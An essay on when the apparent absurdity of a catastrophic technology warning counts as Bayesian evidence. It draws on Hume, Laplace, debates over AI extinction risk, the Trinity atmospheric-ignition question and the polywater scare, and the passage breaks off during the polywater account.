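# When the apparent absurdity of a catastrophic technology risk counts as evidence

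## Basic ideas: absurdity, probability and evidence

A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill or gravely harm a large share of humanity. Extinction, the death of every human being, is the extreme case. The two need separate names because evidence about one may tell us little about the other. When someone warns that a technology could cause such an event, people often reply that the idea is absurd. That reply often ends the discussion, because few people will spend a week checking a claim that seems silly to them. Whether they are right to stop there depends on how much evidence their reaction provides against the claim.

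A warning seemed absurd if many informed people at the time thought it too implausible to need checking. A single person's dismissal does not meet this definition, and neither does a judgment made in hindsight.

A claim can provoke the same feeling of absurdity whether it is true or false. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling stock on the promise that the human voice would soon be sent across the Atlantic. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) quotes the accusers, who called de Forest's statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Engineers sent speech across the ocean within a few years. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) recalls the claim, discussed by the astronomer Carl Sagan in the 1970s, that razor blades stored in a pyramid stay sharp longer. No evidence has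 emerged to support that claim.

Warnings of harm can also turn out right or wrong. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that later evidence showed was not real. A missed warning is a correct warning that nobody acted on in time. An averted catastrophe is a harm that would have happened if people had not acted on the warning. It is easy to mistake for a false alarm because the harm does not occur in either case.

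Nobody can entirely avoid relying on a sense of absurdity, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as a skyscraper and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether mockery was an argument. Alexander replies that even if he had calculated a cost of ten times the budget, he would still have been assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he researched that as well, he would then be assuming that they have no secret construction technology. Every chain of reasoning stops somewhere at a premise that seems silly to doubt. But it is possible to stop too soon, as a person does who hears about evolution and refuses to think further because monkeys obviously cannot turn into humans.

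### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory gives a way to say how much the reaction should count. It needs two numbers.

The first is the prior, the probability given to a claim before a particular piece of evidence comes in. A prior often starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. The set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class, and the choice can matter a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of the probability that a randomly chosen American died during 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans did, which gives 0.9%. If the person was 75 or older, the right figures are 1.36 million out of 16.6 million, or 8.2%, which is more than nine times as high. The narrower class is clearly better here, but the choice is much less obvious for a technology that nobody has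 built before.

The second number is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence does neither, however striking it is.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, joins the two. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

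**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning has a 10% chance of being true before we consider how people react to it, and that 60% of true warnings and 90% of false ones seem absurd when people first hear them. The warning's initial odds are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.67, so the new odds are 1/9 × 0.67, or about 0.074. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, 0.074 ÷ 1.074, or about 0.069. The warning's apparent absurdity therefore lowers its probability from 10% to about 7%.

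If the ratio is instead 0.05, the same steps give odds of 0.0056 and a probability of about 0.6%. At that probability, dismissing the warning because it seems absurd is nearly good enough. The two cases differ in how often *true* warnings seem absurd. If 90% of false warnings seem absurd, a ratio of 0.05 requires that only 4.5% of true ones do.

The ratio can never be lower than the share of true warnings that seem absurd, because the share of false warnings that seem absurd cannot exceed 100%. If 60% of true warnings seem absurd, our 10% claim would fall only to 6.25%, even if every false warning seemed absurd too. Anyone who treats absurdity as close to a refutation must therefore believe that true warnings have hardly ever seemed absurd. That belief about history may be right, but it needs checking.

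This rule is easy to misapply in two ways. One is to count the absurdity twice, by picking a low prior *because* the claim sounds silly and then lowering it again for the same reason. The other is to confuse the strength of a piece of evidence with the claim's final probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a random member of a population in which 3% use heroin. He tests positive on a test that is positive for 95% of users and negative for 90% of non-users. The result is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9.5, but it still leaves only a 22.7% chance that he uses the drug. Conversely, someone who ends at 7% for our warning has good reason to doubt it, even though the absurdity was weak evidence and nearly all of that doubt was already in the prior.

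### Hume, Laplace and extraordinary claims

The idea that strange claims need better evidence comes from eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume starts from the rule that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. We trust witnesses because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something we have seldom or never seen, experience gives us reason both to trust the witness and to doubt the event, and the weaker reason cancels part of the stronger. Hume concludes that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. If a man says he saw the dead rise, Hume compares the chance that the man is lying or mistaken with the chance that it happened, and rejects "the greater miracle", meaning the less likely of the two.

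Hume's most useful example for judging warnings is an Indian prince who wrongly refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thinks he "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience suggested that water could turn hard. In a note, however, Hume distinguishes the extraordinary from the miraculous. People in Sumatra had always seen liquid water in their own climate, but they had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not be sure what it did there. In modern terms, the prince had a bad reference class, because his experience, though long and uniform, came from the wrong conditions.

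The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a numerical example of this idea in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). An urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who lies one time in ten reports that it was white. The prior odds of white are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so the odds become 9 to 999. The probability that the ball was white is therefore 9/1008, less than 1%, even though the witness usually tells the truth.

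A low prior does not always weaken a report this much. In another of Laplace's examples, the witness reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers. That draw was as unlikely as the white ball, yet the report deserves 90% confidence, because a lying witness could name any of 999 false numbers and would rarely pick 79. At the first urn, a lying witness had only one false answer to give. Laplace then supposes that the witness has a stake in number 79 and names it one time in nine when he lies, which lowers the probability to 7.5%. The value of a report depends on how readily the person would have made it if it were false, so judging a warning involves asking how often people raise such alarms without cause and what they stand to gain.

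Later writers loosened Laplace's principle. Laplace called an event extraordinary if it belonged to a class that contained very few of the possible outcomes, which is something one can count. In 1900 the psychologist Théodore Flournoy stated a "principle of Laplace" in which the weight of proof must match the *strangeness* of the fact, as Psi Encyclopedia's *Théodore Flournoy* records. Sagan's version, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", became famous, and Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". People could then apply the principle to anything that went against majority opinion.

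Following Hume, Deming argues that a claim is extraordinary only if a mass of evidence contradicts that exact claim, not merely because it is new or unpopular. Ten million falling stones are no evidence against a flying machine, because stones have no engines or wings. This is a useful correction, but Deming takes it too far when he holds that past failures of an experiment stop counting once a single condition changes. No two cases match in every respect, so under that rule we could never use past evidence to judge a new case. Evidence from partly similar cases still supports a prior, though a less certain one.

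### The four-cell table

To find the likelihood ratio for seeming absurd, one has to sort past warnings by whether they seemed absurd and whether they proved correct, which gives four cells. Here are 1,000 imaginary warnings sorted this way, with the same invented percentages as before.

| | Proved true | Proved false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed absurd | 60 | 810 | 870 |
| Seemed plausible | 40 | 90 | 130 |
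| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 870 warnings that seemed absurd, 60 were true, which matches the 7% calculated with Bayes' rule. Of the 130 that seemed plausible, 40 were true, or 31%. In this made-up example, seeming plausible is stronger evidence that a warning is true than seeming absurd is that it is false.

Arguments about absurdity usually cite only one group. A believer picks from the 60 pioneers whom everyone laughed at, while a sceptic picks from the 810 cranks who were also laughed at. Both lists can be accurate, but neither gives the ratio, which compares 60 out of 100 pioneers with 810 out of 900 cranks. Sagan made the point in the book that spread his slogan, in a line quoted in Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes*: people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the clown."

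A large number of cases in which two things occur together may be no evidence that one causes the other. Matute and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, describe a pill after which 80 of 100 patients recover, when 80 of 100 also recover without it. People in such experiments often credit the pill anyway.

Missing records can cause the same error. Francis Bacon retold an old story, which the James Lind Library reproduces, about a man who was shown a temple's paintings of sailors who had made vows to the gods and survived shipwreck. He asked where the pictures were of those who had made their vows and drowned. The story illustrates an observation selection effect, a distortion in the record that arises because only survivors can look at it. The effect is complete for extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct warning that went unheeded. The record would therefore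 contain no such cases, however great the danger was.

Yudkowsky argues that crying "Absurd!" has been such a bad guide to the last few centuries that people would have done better to say "I don't know". A reader objected beneath the essay that this judges the reaction only by the absurd-sounding things that happened and leaves out the many that never did. The objection is sound, but it does not show that the reaction is a good guide. That would also require counting what happened and what didn't, both among things that sounded absurd and among things that did not.

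### Improbable, unprecedented, absurd

People often use "improbable", "unprecedented" and "absurd" as if they meant the same thing. An event is improbable if its probability is low, and unprecedented if no past case of it exists. Absurdity is a reaction in the listener. An event can have any combination of these properties. In Laplace's urn of a million numbers, drawing 475,813 has a probability of one in a million, yet it surprises no one. Ice was unprecedented for Hume's Indian prince but is ordinary in a Russian winter.

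In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling described a tendency in military planning "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that planners have not considered looks strange to them, they think that what looks strange is improbable, and they see no need to consider what they think is improbable. This reasoning is circular, and the planners never estimate a probability.

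"Absurd" can mean that a claim seems wrong at first, or that it is almost certainly false. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay draws this distinction, and another calculates how much accuracy is lost by treating the first as the second. Suppose someone gives every "absurd" claim a probability of 1%, and nine in ten such claims prove false. For ten claims, someone who had said 10% each time would have given the actual results about four times as much probability. The 10% estimate is ten times higher for the one true claim, which outweighs its slightly lower confidence that each of the other nine is false.

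### Belief and action

Laplace separated the question of how probable a warning is from the question of whether to act on it. His rule for conduct was to multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability and compare the totals. If a harm would cost 1,000 units, the expected loss is 70 units at a probability of 7% and 6 units at 0.6%. A check that costs 1 unit and reliably prevents the harm is worth making in both cases, even for someone who is nearly sure the warning is false. A ban that is just as reliable but costs 50 units is worth it only at 7%. The size of the likelihood ratio therefore matters most for expensive precautions, and thinking a warning is probably false is a poor reason to refuse a cheap one.

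Taken alone, this rule seems to favor whoever predicts the largest disaster. Laplace addressed this problem in Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt about whether it exists. He replied that the size of the promise is itself a reason for doubt, since a deceiver has every motive to promise as much as possible. He compared the case to a witness who profits by announcing the highest number in an urn. Suppose the witness lies one time in ten and names the highest number in half of his lies. The more numbers the urn holds, the less likely he is to be telling the truth when he announces the highest one, and this probability falls fast enough that the number multiplied by it never exceeds 20. Laplace's reply works when the person giving the warning can choose the size of the stakes, but it is much weaker when the size follows from a physical mechanism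 that other people can examine.

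## Finding out why a risk claim seems absurd

Two people can call the same warning absurd for different reasons. One may have noticed that it breaks a law of physics by needing energy to appear from nowhere, which is strong evidence against it. The other may think it sounds like a film, which is weak evidence at best. Anyone judging the reaction therefore has to find out what caused it. It also helps to check that the absurd-sounding claim is the one people are making. For example, someone who rejects evolution because monkeys cannot turn into humans is rejecting a claim that no biologist believes.

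### The absurdity heuristic

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick and usually good answer. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky describes one that treats an event as improbable when it does not look like the kind of thing that happens. It lets people reject the idea of an egg unscrambling itself without knowing any physics. LessWrong's entry *Absurdity heuristic* calls the shortcut "epistemic hygiene" because it removes a lot of nonsense with little effort.

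Yudkowsky stresses that a heuristic is not necessarily a bias, a point he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. Most things fall when we let go of them, so it is sensible to expect the next one to fall, even though helium balloons rise. The shortcut turns into a bias when people rely on it where they had reason to expect it to fail. Yudkowsky gives three such situations:

- We know the underlying law. Someone who can calculate that the balloon will rise should trust the calculation over how odd a rising object looks.
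- We have abstract evidence, such as statistics. Yudkowsky's example is research finding that extra spending on medicine brings no net benefit. The research may be wrong, but "medicine cures people" does not refute it.
- The surface of things changes over the period in question. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of the future over about fifty years.

The last situation matters most for new technology. *Why is the Future So Absurd?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) suggests why experience doesn't teach people to expect a strange future. Looking back, we see the world move from arrangements that seem odd to us, such as nearly everyone being a peasant farmer, towards ones we consider normal, so we conclude that the world becomes less absurd over time. Yudkowsky recommends imagining history in reverse, with our electrical appliances vanishing and all of us going back to farming, and expecting the future to feel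 at least that strange. If he is right, the strangeness of a forecast for fifty years ahead is only weak evidence against it. Strangeness doesn't support the forecast either, because people can imagine far more strange futures than can come true.

### Theory, precedent and scale

A conflict with well-tested theory is the best reason to find a warning absurd. Yudkowsky notes that many events of the twentieth century would have seemed bizarre to a Victorian, but none violated the conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. True claims almost never require such a violation, so the likelihood ratio for a warning that requires one should be close to zero. But one has to check that the theory covers the case. A reader replied that nuclear reactions violate the law as physicists stated it in the 1850s. Physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

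When a risk claim seems absurd because it conflicts with a theory, the weight of that evidence comes from the tests the theory has passed. A calculation from confirmed theory can sometimes justify odds of a million to one, but a gut feeling of absurdity cannot. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment in which people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which would justify odds of only 9 to 1.

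Lack of precedent is evidence against a risk only to the extent that the event has had chances to happen. Suppose a valley has a 1% chance of a great flood each year. It will go fifty years without one about 60% of the time, so fifty years without a great flood are only weak evidence against the danger, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6. For a machine that nobody has built, the ratio is 1. People tend to give lack of precedent much more weight than this. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains in which residents treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst possible. Dams stopped the small floods, so people took fewer precautions. Floods became rarer, but each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose.

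Large disasters are rarer than small ones, so the scale of a predicted disaster is a fair reason for a lower prior. Beyond that, scale should count against the claim only through the extra steps that a larger disaster needs. A disease that kills a billion people has to spread much further than one that kills a thousand, and epidemiologists can study whether it would. Our feelings are a poor guide to scale. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

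Scale can also make people overestimate remote risks. *Three Biases That Made Me Believe in AI Risk* points out that we write huge stakes as powers of ten but probabilities as percentages. Hardly anyone will write a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point, so people settle on a larger number. That is a useful warning about multiplying a guess by an enormous stake. But the essay also suggests that AI safety work has less than one chance in 10^50 of being effective, which leaves no room for a mistake in the argument behind the figure.

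### King's case for calling AI risk ridiculous

The remaining grounds are harder to weigh because people seldom spell them out. Christopher King tried to do so in *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin.) King imagines a sceptic, Bob, and a worried Alice, and builds the best case for Bob's gut reaction. King calls this case extremely strong but finds Alice's arguments at least as strong.

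Bob infers from a trend that humans will not go extinct. For 12,000 years, the total value of what humans consume has grown along a line that looks straight on a graph with logarithmic scales, and extinction would break that line. Without this history, he would have no reason to expect a future that suits us, because most possible arrangements of matter contain no people.

King admits in a footnote that the graph has a serious problem, since its horizontal axis covers only the years before 2047 and the line gives no prediction from then on. A reader added that the formula gives imaginary numbers for world output after that date, so if Bob trusts it, he should expect something unprecedented within thirty years. Other readers objected that the graph measures goods, which machines could go on producing without us, and that no civilisation can learn from its own past apocalypses. One offered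 a rival trend, that almost every species has died out, including every other human species.

The trend is decent evidence against dangers that existed throughout those 12,000 years, because they had many chances to break it. It is almost no evidence about a danger from a new kind of machine, because the past would look the same whether or not that machine turned out to be deadly.

Bob's next premise is that clever arguments fail in unexpected ways. Many good theories have proved wrong, and one participant in the discussion cited Marxist arguments that capitalism would collapse. In the AI debate, too, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that in the early 2000s the case for a very sudden leap in AI abilities had significant gaps, because its supporters had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments.

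This premise deserves weight, but when an argument fails, we only return to what we would have believed without it. In the comments, King guesses that Yudkowsky's model of AI, which makes catastrophe nearly certain, has a 20% chance of being right. King then adds 40 percentage points for catastrophe from other causes, for a total of 60%. So if the model is wrong, King still puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% (40 of the remaining 80 points). Bob gets a low figure only because he falls back on the 12,000-year trend.

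King grants that science fiction often predicts real progress, but argues that an idea's appearance there should still lower Bob's confidence in it. Bob rarely hears about ideas that are both wrong and dull, so an idea that makes a good story may have reached him only for that reason.

Suppose that out of 1,000 ideas, 100 are true and 200 make good stories, with no connection between the two, so that 20 are both. Bob hears of every idea that is true or makes a good story. That gives him 80 ideas that make dull stories, all of them true, and 200 that make good ones, of which 20 are true. Among the ideas Bob has heard, those that resemble fiction are far less likely to be true than the rest, but 10% of them are still true, the same share as among the original 1,000. Resemblance to fiction therefore cancels whatever Bob had inferred from an idea's popularity, but it gives him no reason to think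 the idea less likely than the base rate.

One of King's readers similarly argued that if how cool an idea looks has nothing to do with whether it comes true, appearing in fiction should not change its probability. The reader added that fiction also influences what people try to build, citing tablets as a success and jetpacks as a failure.

Resemblance to religious prophecy works in much the same way. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the idea that people invent AI doom out of a psychological need for a god-like or demonic figure. Such a need would explain why the belief spreads without good evidence, so the number of believers would be weaker evidence that it is true. But the need has no bearing on whether the proposed mechanism would work. Yudkowsky makes a comparison with a novel about an asteroid strike. A critic might fairly call the novel apocalyptic and naive, but we would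 still need astronomy to learn how often asteroids hit the Earth.

Finally, Bob distrusts Alice because she gains if he believes her. She gets status and donations even if the danger is not real, and his help makes her safer if it is. King adds that an unconvincing argument from someone so motivated may even count against her claim, presumably because she would have used a better one if she had it. King also cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's theory that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI companies, because nobody wants to fall behind.

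Motives matter when we have only the speaker's word, as with Laplace's witness who had a stake in the number he announced. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recommends the related test of asking why a claim came to your attention at all. The plan for Neom deserves some scrutiny because the Saudi government backs it, but Alexander dismisses that backing on the grounds that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree. He admits that he hates this kind of argument from motive. Such arguments are also easy to use selectively, since people who sell a technology have reasons to play down its dangers.

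### Believers who do not act

Another reason for doubt is that people who say the world may end often carry on as normal. How much this counts depends on how people behave when a danger is real. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Three quarters of the people who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored the smoke. Inaction in a group is therefore weak evidence that there is no danger, because each person may be taking the others' calm as a sign of safety.

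In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts that he found the arguments about AI strong enough to take seriously but could not feel the danger. When he asked a colleague how to picture AI killing everyone, the colleague answered "whirling knives". Carlsmith treated his lack of fear as an important sign that the arguments might be wrong. He later gave it less weight, partly because people react the same way to things that are certainly true. Most of us know that we will die, for example, but don't feel it until a doctor shows us scans of a fatal illness.

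Inaction is stronger evidence of disbelief when the precaution is easy and the believer would be the one to suffer. An engineer who says a bridge is about to fall and drives over it every morning probably doesn't believe it. Investors also lose money when they are wrong, and *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the argument that market signals are evidence against superintelligence arriving soon, if prices reflect all available information. That argument is about when the technology will arrive, and prices are a poor guide to the chance of extinction because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

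### Counting the same strangeness twice

After we identify the grounds, we should count each one only once. In the four-cell table, learning that a warning seemed absurd lowered its probability from 10% to 7%. Someone who starts with the rate at which absurd-sounding warnings come true is therefore already at 7%. If they lower that figure again because this warning sounds absurd, they reach 4.7% without learning anything new. With the stronger likelihood ratio of 0.05, the same mistake turns 0.6% into 0.03%, which is about twenty times too low. We can catch this mistake by asking whether the starting figure would have been different if the claim had sounded ordinary.

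Counting one reason under several names can have the same effect. Suppose Bob starts at a probability of 10% and halves the odds because the claim is unprecedented, again because it sounds like science fiction, and again because only odd people believe it. He ends at 1.4%. If all three reasons come from the claim being unfamiliar, he should have halved the odds only once, which gives 5.3%. King's premises overlap in this way, since a good story and a self-interested speaker both explain how an idea could spread without being true.

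A low prior can also affect how people read new evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, found that people with strong opinions tend to accept evidence for their own side at face value and examine the other side's critically. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, points out that some biases in reading evidence break no rule of good reasoning. It is reasonable, for example, to doubt a report of something very unlikely. But the prior in Bayes' rule already accounts for that doubt, so discounting the report as well counts it twice. Laplace's witness, for example, reported a white ball. Someone who cuts the report's likelihood ratio from 9 to 2 because white is so unlikely, and then also applies the low prior, gets a probability of 0.2% instead of 0.9%.

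### After checking the argument

Another mistake is to give the first reaction its full weight after examining the argument. Yudkowsky explains the underlying rule in *Argument Screens Off Authority* with the example of a garden sprinkler. The path is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on, and the sprinkler runs for 10% of the night. If we know only that it is night, the chance that the path is slippery is 9%. If we also see that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%. Seeing the sprinkler "screens off" the fact that it is night, which no longer matters because it was only a clue about whether the sprinkler was on.

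A sense of absurdity can be a clue of this sort, because strange claims often rest on bad arguments. Suppose that 10% of absurd-sounding warnings and 40% of plausible-sounding ones have an argument that survives careful checking, and that half the warnings with such an argument are true and none of the others are. Before any checking, an absurd-sounding warning has a 5% chance of being true and a plausible-sounding one has a 20% chance. If the argument survives, the chance is 50% in both cases. Someone who still puts the absurd-sounding warning at 5% has ignored the check, and someone who averages 5% and 50% to get about 28% is still counting the absurdity as evidence after the check has made it irrelevant.

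The rule assumes that we can judge the argument and that the reaction reflected nothing else, but real cases don't always meet these conditions. Yudkowsky accepts that a good authority still deserves slightly more trust than someone making the same argument, because the authority is more likely to know of evidence against it. Some steps in an argument also depend on judgment that takes decades to acquire. A feeling that something is wrong may therefore deserve a little weight even when we cannot find the flaw, particularly if we know the field well.

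The same reasoning applies to Bob's complaint about Alice's motives. Once he has checked her argument, her motives matter mainly because they may have led her to leave something out, and he can look for that. Several of King's readers similarly thought the gut reactions were a reasonable way to decide whether to look into a subject, but a poor substitute for looking into it.

### Arguments one cannot refute

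Checking the arguments for a claim is little help to people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

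Alexander concluded that in ancient history a false argument sounded as convincing to him as a true one. A convincing argument therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, so the right response was to keep his prior and trust the professors. He thinks most people should treat most strange ideas this way, since otherwise any skilled talker could draw them into a fraud or a terrorist group. Even the cleverest people he knows sometimes ignore convincing arguments. For example, he has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that we live in a computer simulation, but he has never met anyone who fully lives by it.

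This defence of the gut reaction is good but limited. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most fields, and he notes that what sounds weird depends on one's company, since in some circles it is weird to believe that astrology doesn't work. He also says that only people who lack this defence can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false. He goes further than his own reasoning allows when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged, and a prior of 5% may be enough to justify a cheap precaution.

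Carlsmith argues against relying on gut reactions because his own didn't reflect information he already had. He had long expected AI to improve quickly, yet he was startled when it did. When researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town in 2023 and the characters held a Valentine's Day party, he suddenly felt that he might be living in a simulation himself. He had already thought it very likely that someone would build such a thing, so seeing it should hardly have changed how likely that seemed.

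We can test a risk estimate by checking it against what we expect to learn. To be consistent, it must equal the average of the estimates we might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 1% chance but thinks there is a 20% chance that new evidence will raise this to 10%. That possibility alone contributes 2% to the average, so 1% is too low. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that their estimate will later rise tenfold.

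Carlsmith had made this mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the advanced systems that could cause one at 65%. Together these figures implied that he would be about 92% sure of surviving such systems once they existed. He expected to be much more frightened than that if he faced machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

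Under the test, a sceptic can still expect to become somewhat more worried. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill. The risk of death starts at 8%. A mile downstream, the passengers will probably find no sign ruling out a waterfall, and the risk will rise to 10%, although they will most likely survive. Future fear can also be less reliable than present calm. Someone with a phobia of flying should not raise their estimate of a crash because they know they will panic on board.

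Carlsmith also warns against treating off-the-cuff numbers too strictly. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10^50 and then one in 10^40. That ten-billion-fold difference shows only that people are bad at producing such numbers. If an old estimate was wrong, he thinks it is better to say "oops" than to defend it to stay consistent.

This test doesn't require judging the disputed argument, so it works even in a field where every argument sounds convincing. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe less than one chance in a thousand because no leading journal has published the case for it. They can ask how likely such a paper is in the next ten years and what probability they would give catastrophe after it appeared. If the answers are 10% and more than 1%, their figure today should already be more than 10% of 1%, which is one in a thousand.

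## Claims that physics could settle: burning the atmosphere, polywater and particle colliders

People who cannot judge an argument have to rely on indirect tests of this kind, but physicists can often check a frightening claim directly. Since 1942 scientists have asked several times whether an experiment might end life on Earth, and each time their colleagues' calculations and measurements were reassuring. It is harder to say how reassuring they should have been, because the safety margins differed enormously and some calculations contained mistakes.

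### Setting fire to the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. As Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* explains, Teller feared that the bomb's heat would make light nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. According to Physics Today, the two men concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that the atmosphere would not ignite.

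Hans Bethe, who went on to head the project's theoretical division, estimated that the bomb would not make the air nearly hot or dense enough to ignite, although nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* reproduces an interview in which Bethe said he had been completely certain of his conclusion before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. His one worry was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped to design, might not work.

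Writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, however, Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" and said it needed examining in great detail. He also told a Senate committee, as Time reported, that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". The people best placed to judge the idea therefore did not find it absurd, even though they were nearly sure it was wrong.

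The fullest calculation came a year after Trinity, in Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Fusion between colliding nitrogen nuclei produces the energy. The main loss is light, which hot electrons emit and which escapes because air is transparent. The three physicists compared the rates of energy production and loss at each temperature.

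They still didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed that nuclei with enough energy would react whenever they touched, that each reaction would release as much energy as any plausible one could, and that all of this energy would stay where it was produced. Even under these worst-case assumptions, they found that the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", a line quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

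The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were only around twice the gains. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, and a fission bomb would need over a thousand tonnes of fuel to do so, even if none of the energy were wasted. In such a large ball of hot air, the escaping light would also pick up energy from the electrons, which would cool the air further.

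The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and that further work was "highly desirable". According to Y-12, the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Harry Reynolds and a colleague later fired nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen and found that they reacted too rarely for ignition to be a credible threat. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to burn the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

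Many accounts of Trinity include a figure of about three in a million for the chance of disaster. It comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would go ahead only if calculations put the chance below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in *three million*, which is one-ninth as large.

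No known calculation supports either number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent suspects that Compton did give the figure, since Compton never corrected Buck in print. If so, it is evidence about how much risk Compton would accept in wartime, but not about how likely the atmosphere was to ignite.

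### Polywater

The next scare was about a substance that turned out not to exist. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet researcher, condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and found a strange, dense liquid at the bottom. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) describes how Boris Deryagin, a famous Moscow chemist, took over the work. His team reported that the liquid froze at −40°C and boiled at about 200°C. Deryagin came to believe it was the most stable form of water, which implied that any ordinary water touching it would eventually turn into it.

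In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, an American expert on identifying chemicals by the light they absorb, and his colleagues reported in *Science* that the liquid matched no known substance. They proposed that its water molecules had linked into a polymer, and called the liquid polywater. One crystallographer told *Physics Today* that this was the most exciting work since the discovery of noble-gas compounds, while other experts reserved judgment.

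That October the physicist Frank Donahoe wrote in *Nature* that he regarded polywater as "the most dangerous material on earth". He urged scientists to treat it like a deadly virus until someone showed that it was safe. Time reported his fear that escaped polywater would feed on natural water and turn the Earth into a "reasonable facsimile of Venus". Lippincott thought the danger was slight.

Donahoe's reasoning was sound if one accepted what Deryagin believed. His advice was also easy to follow because, according to Time, little more than a thimbleful of polywater existed.

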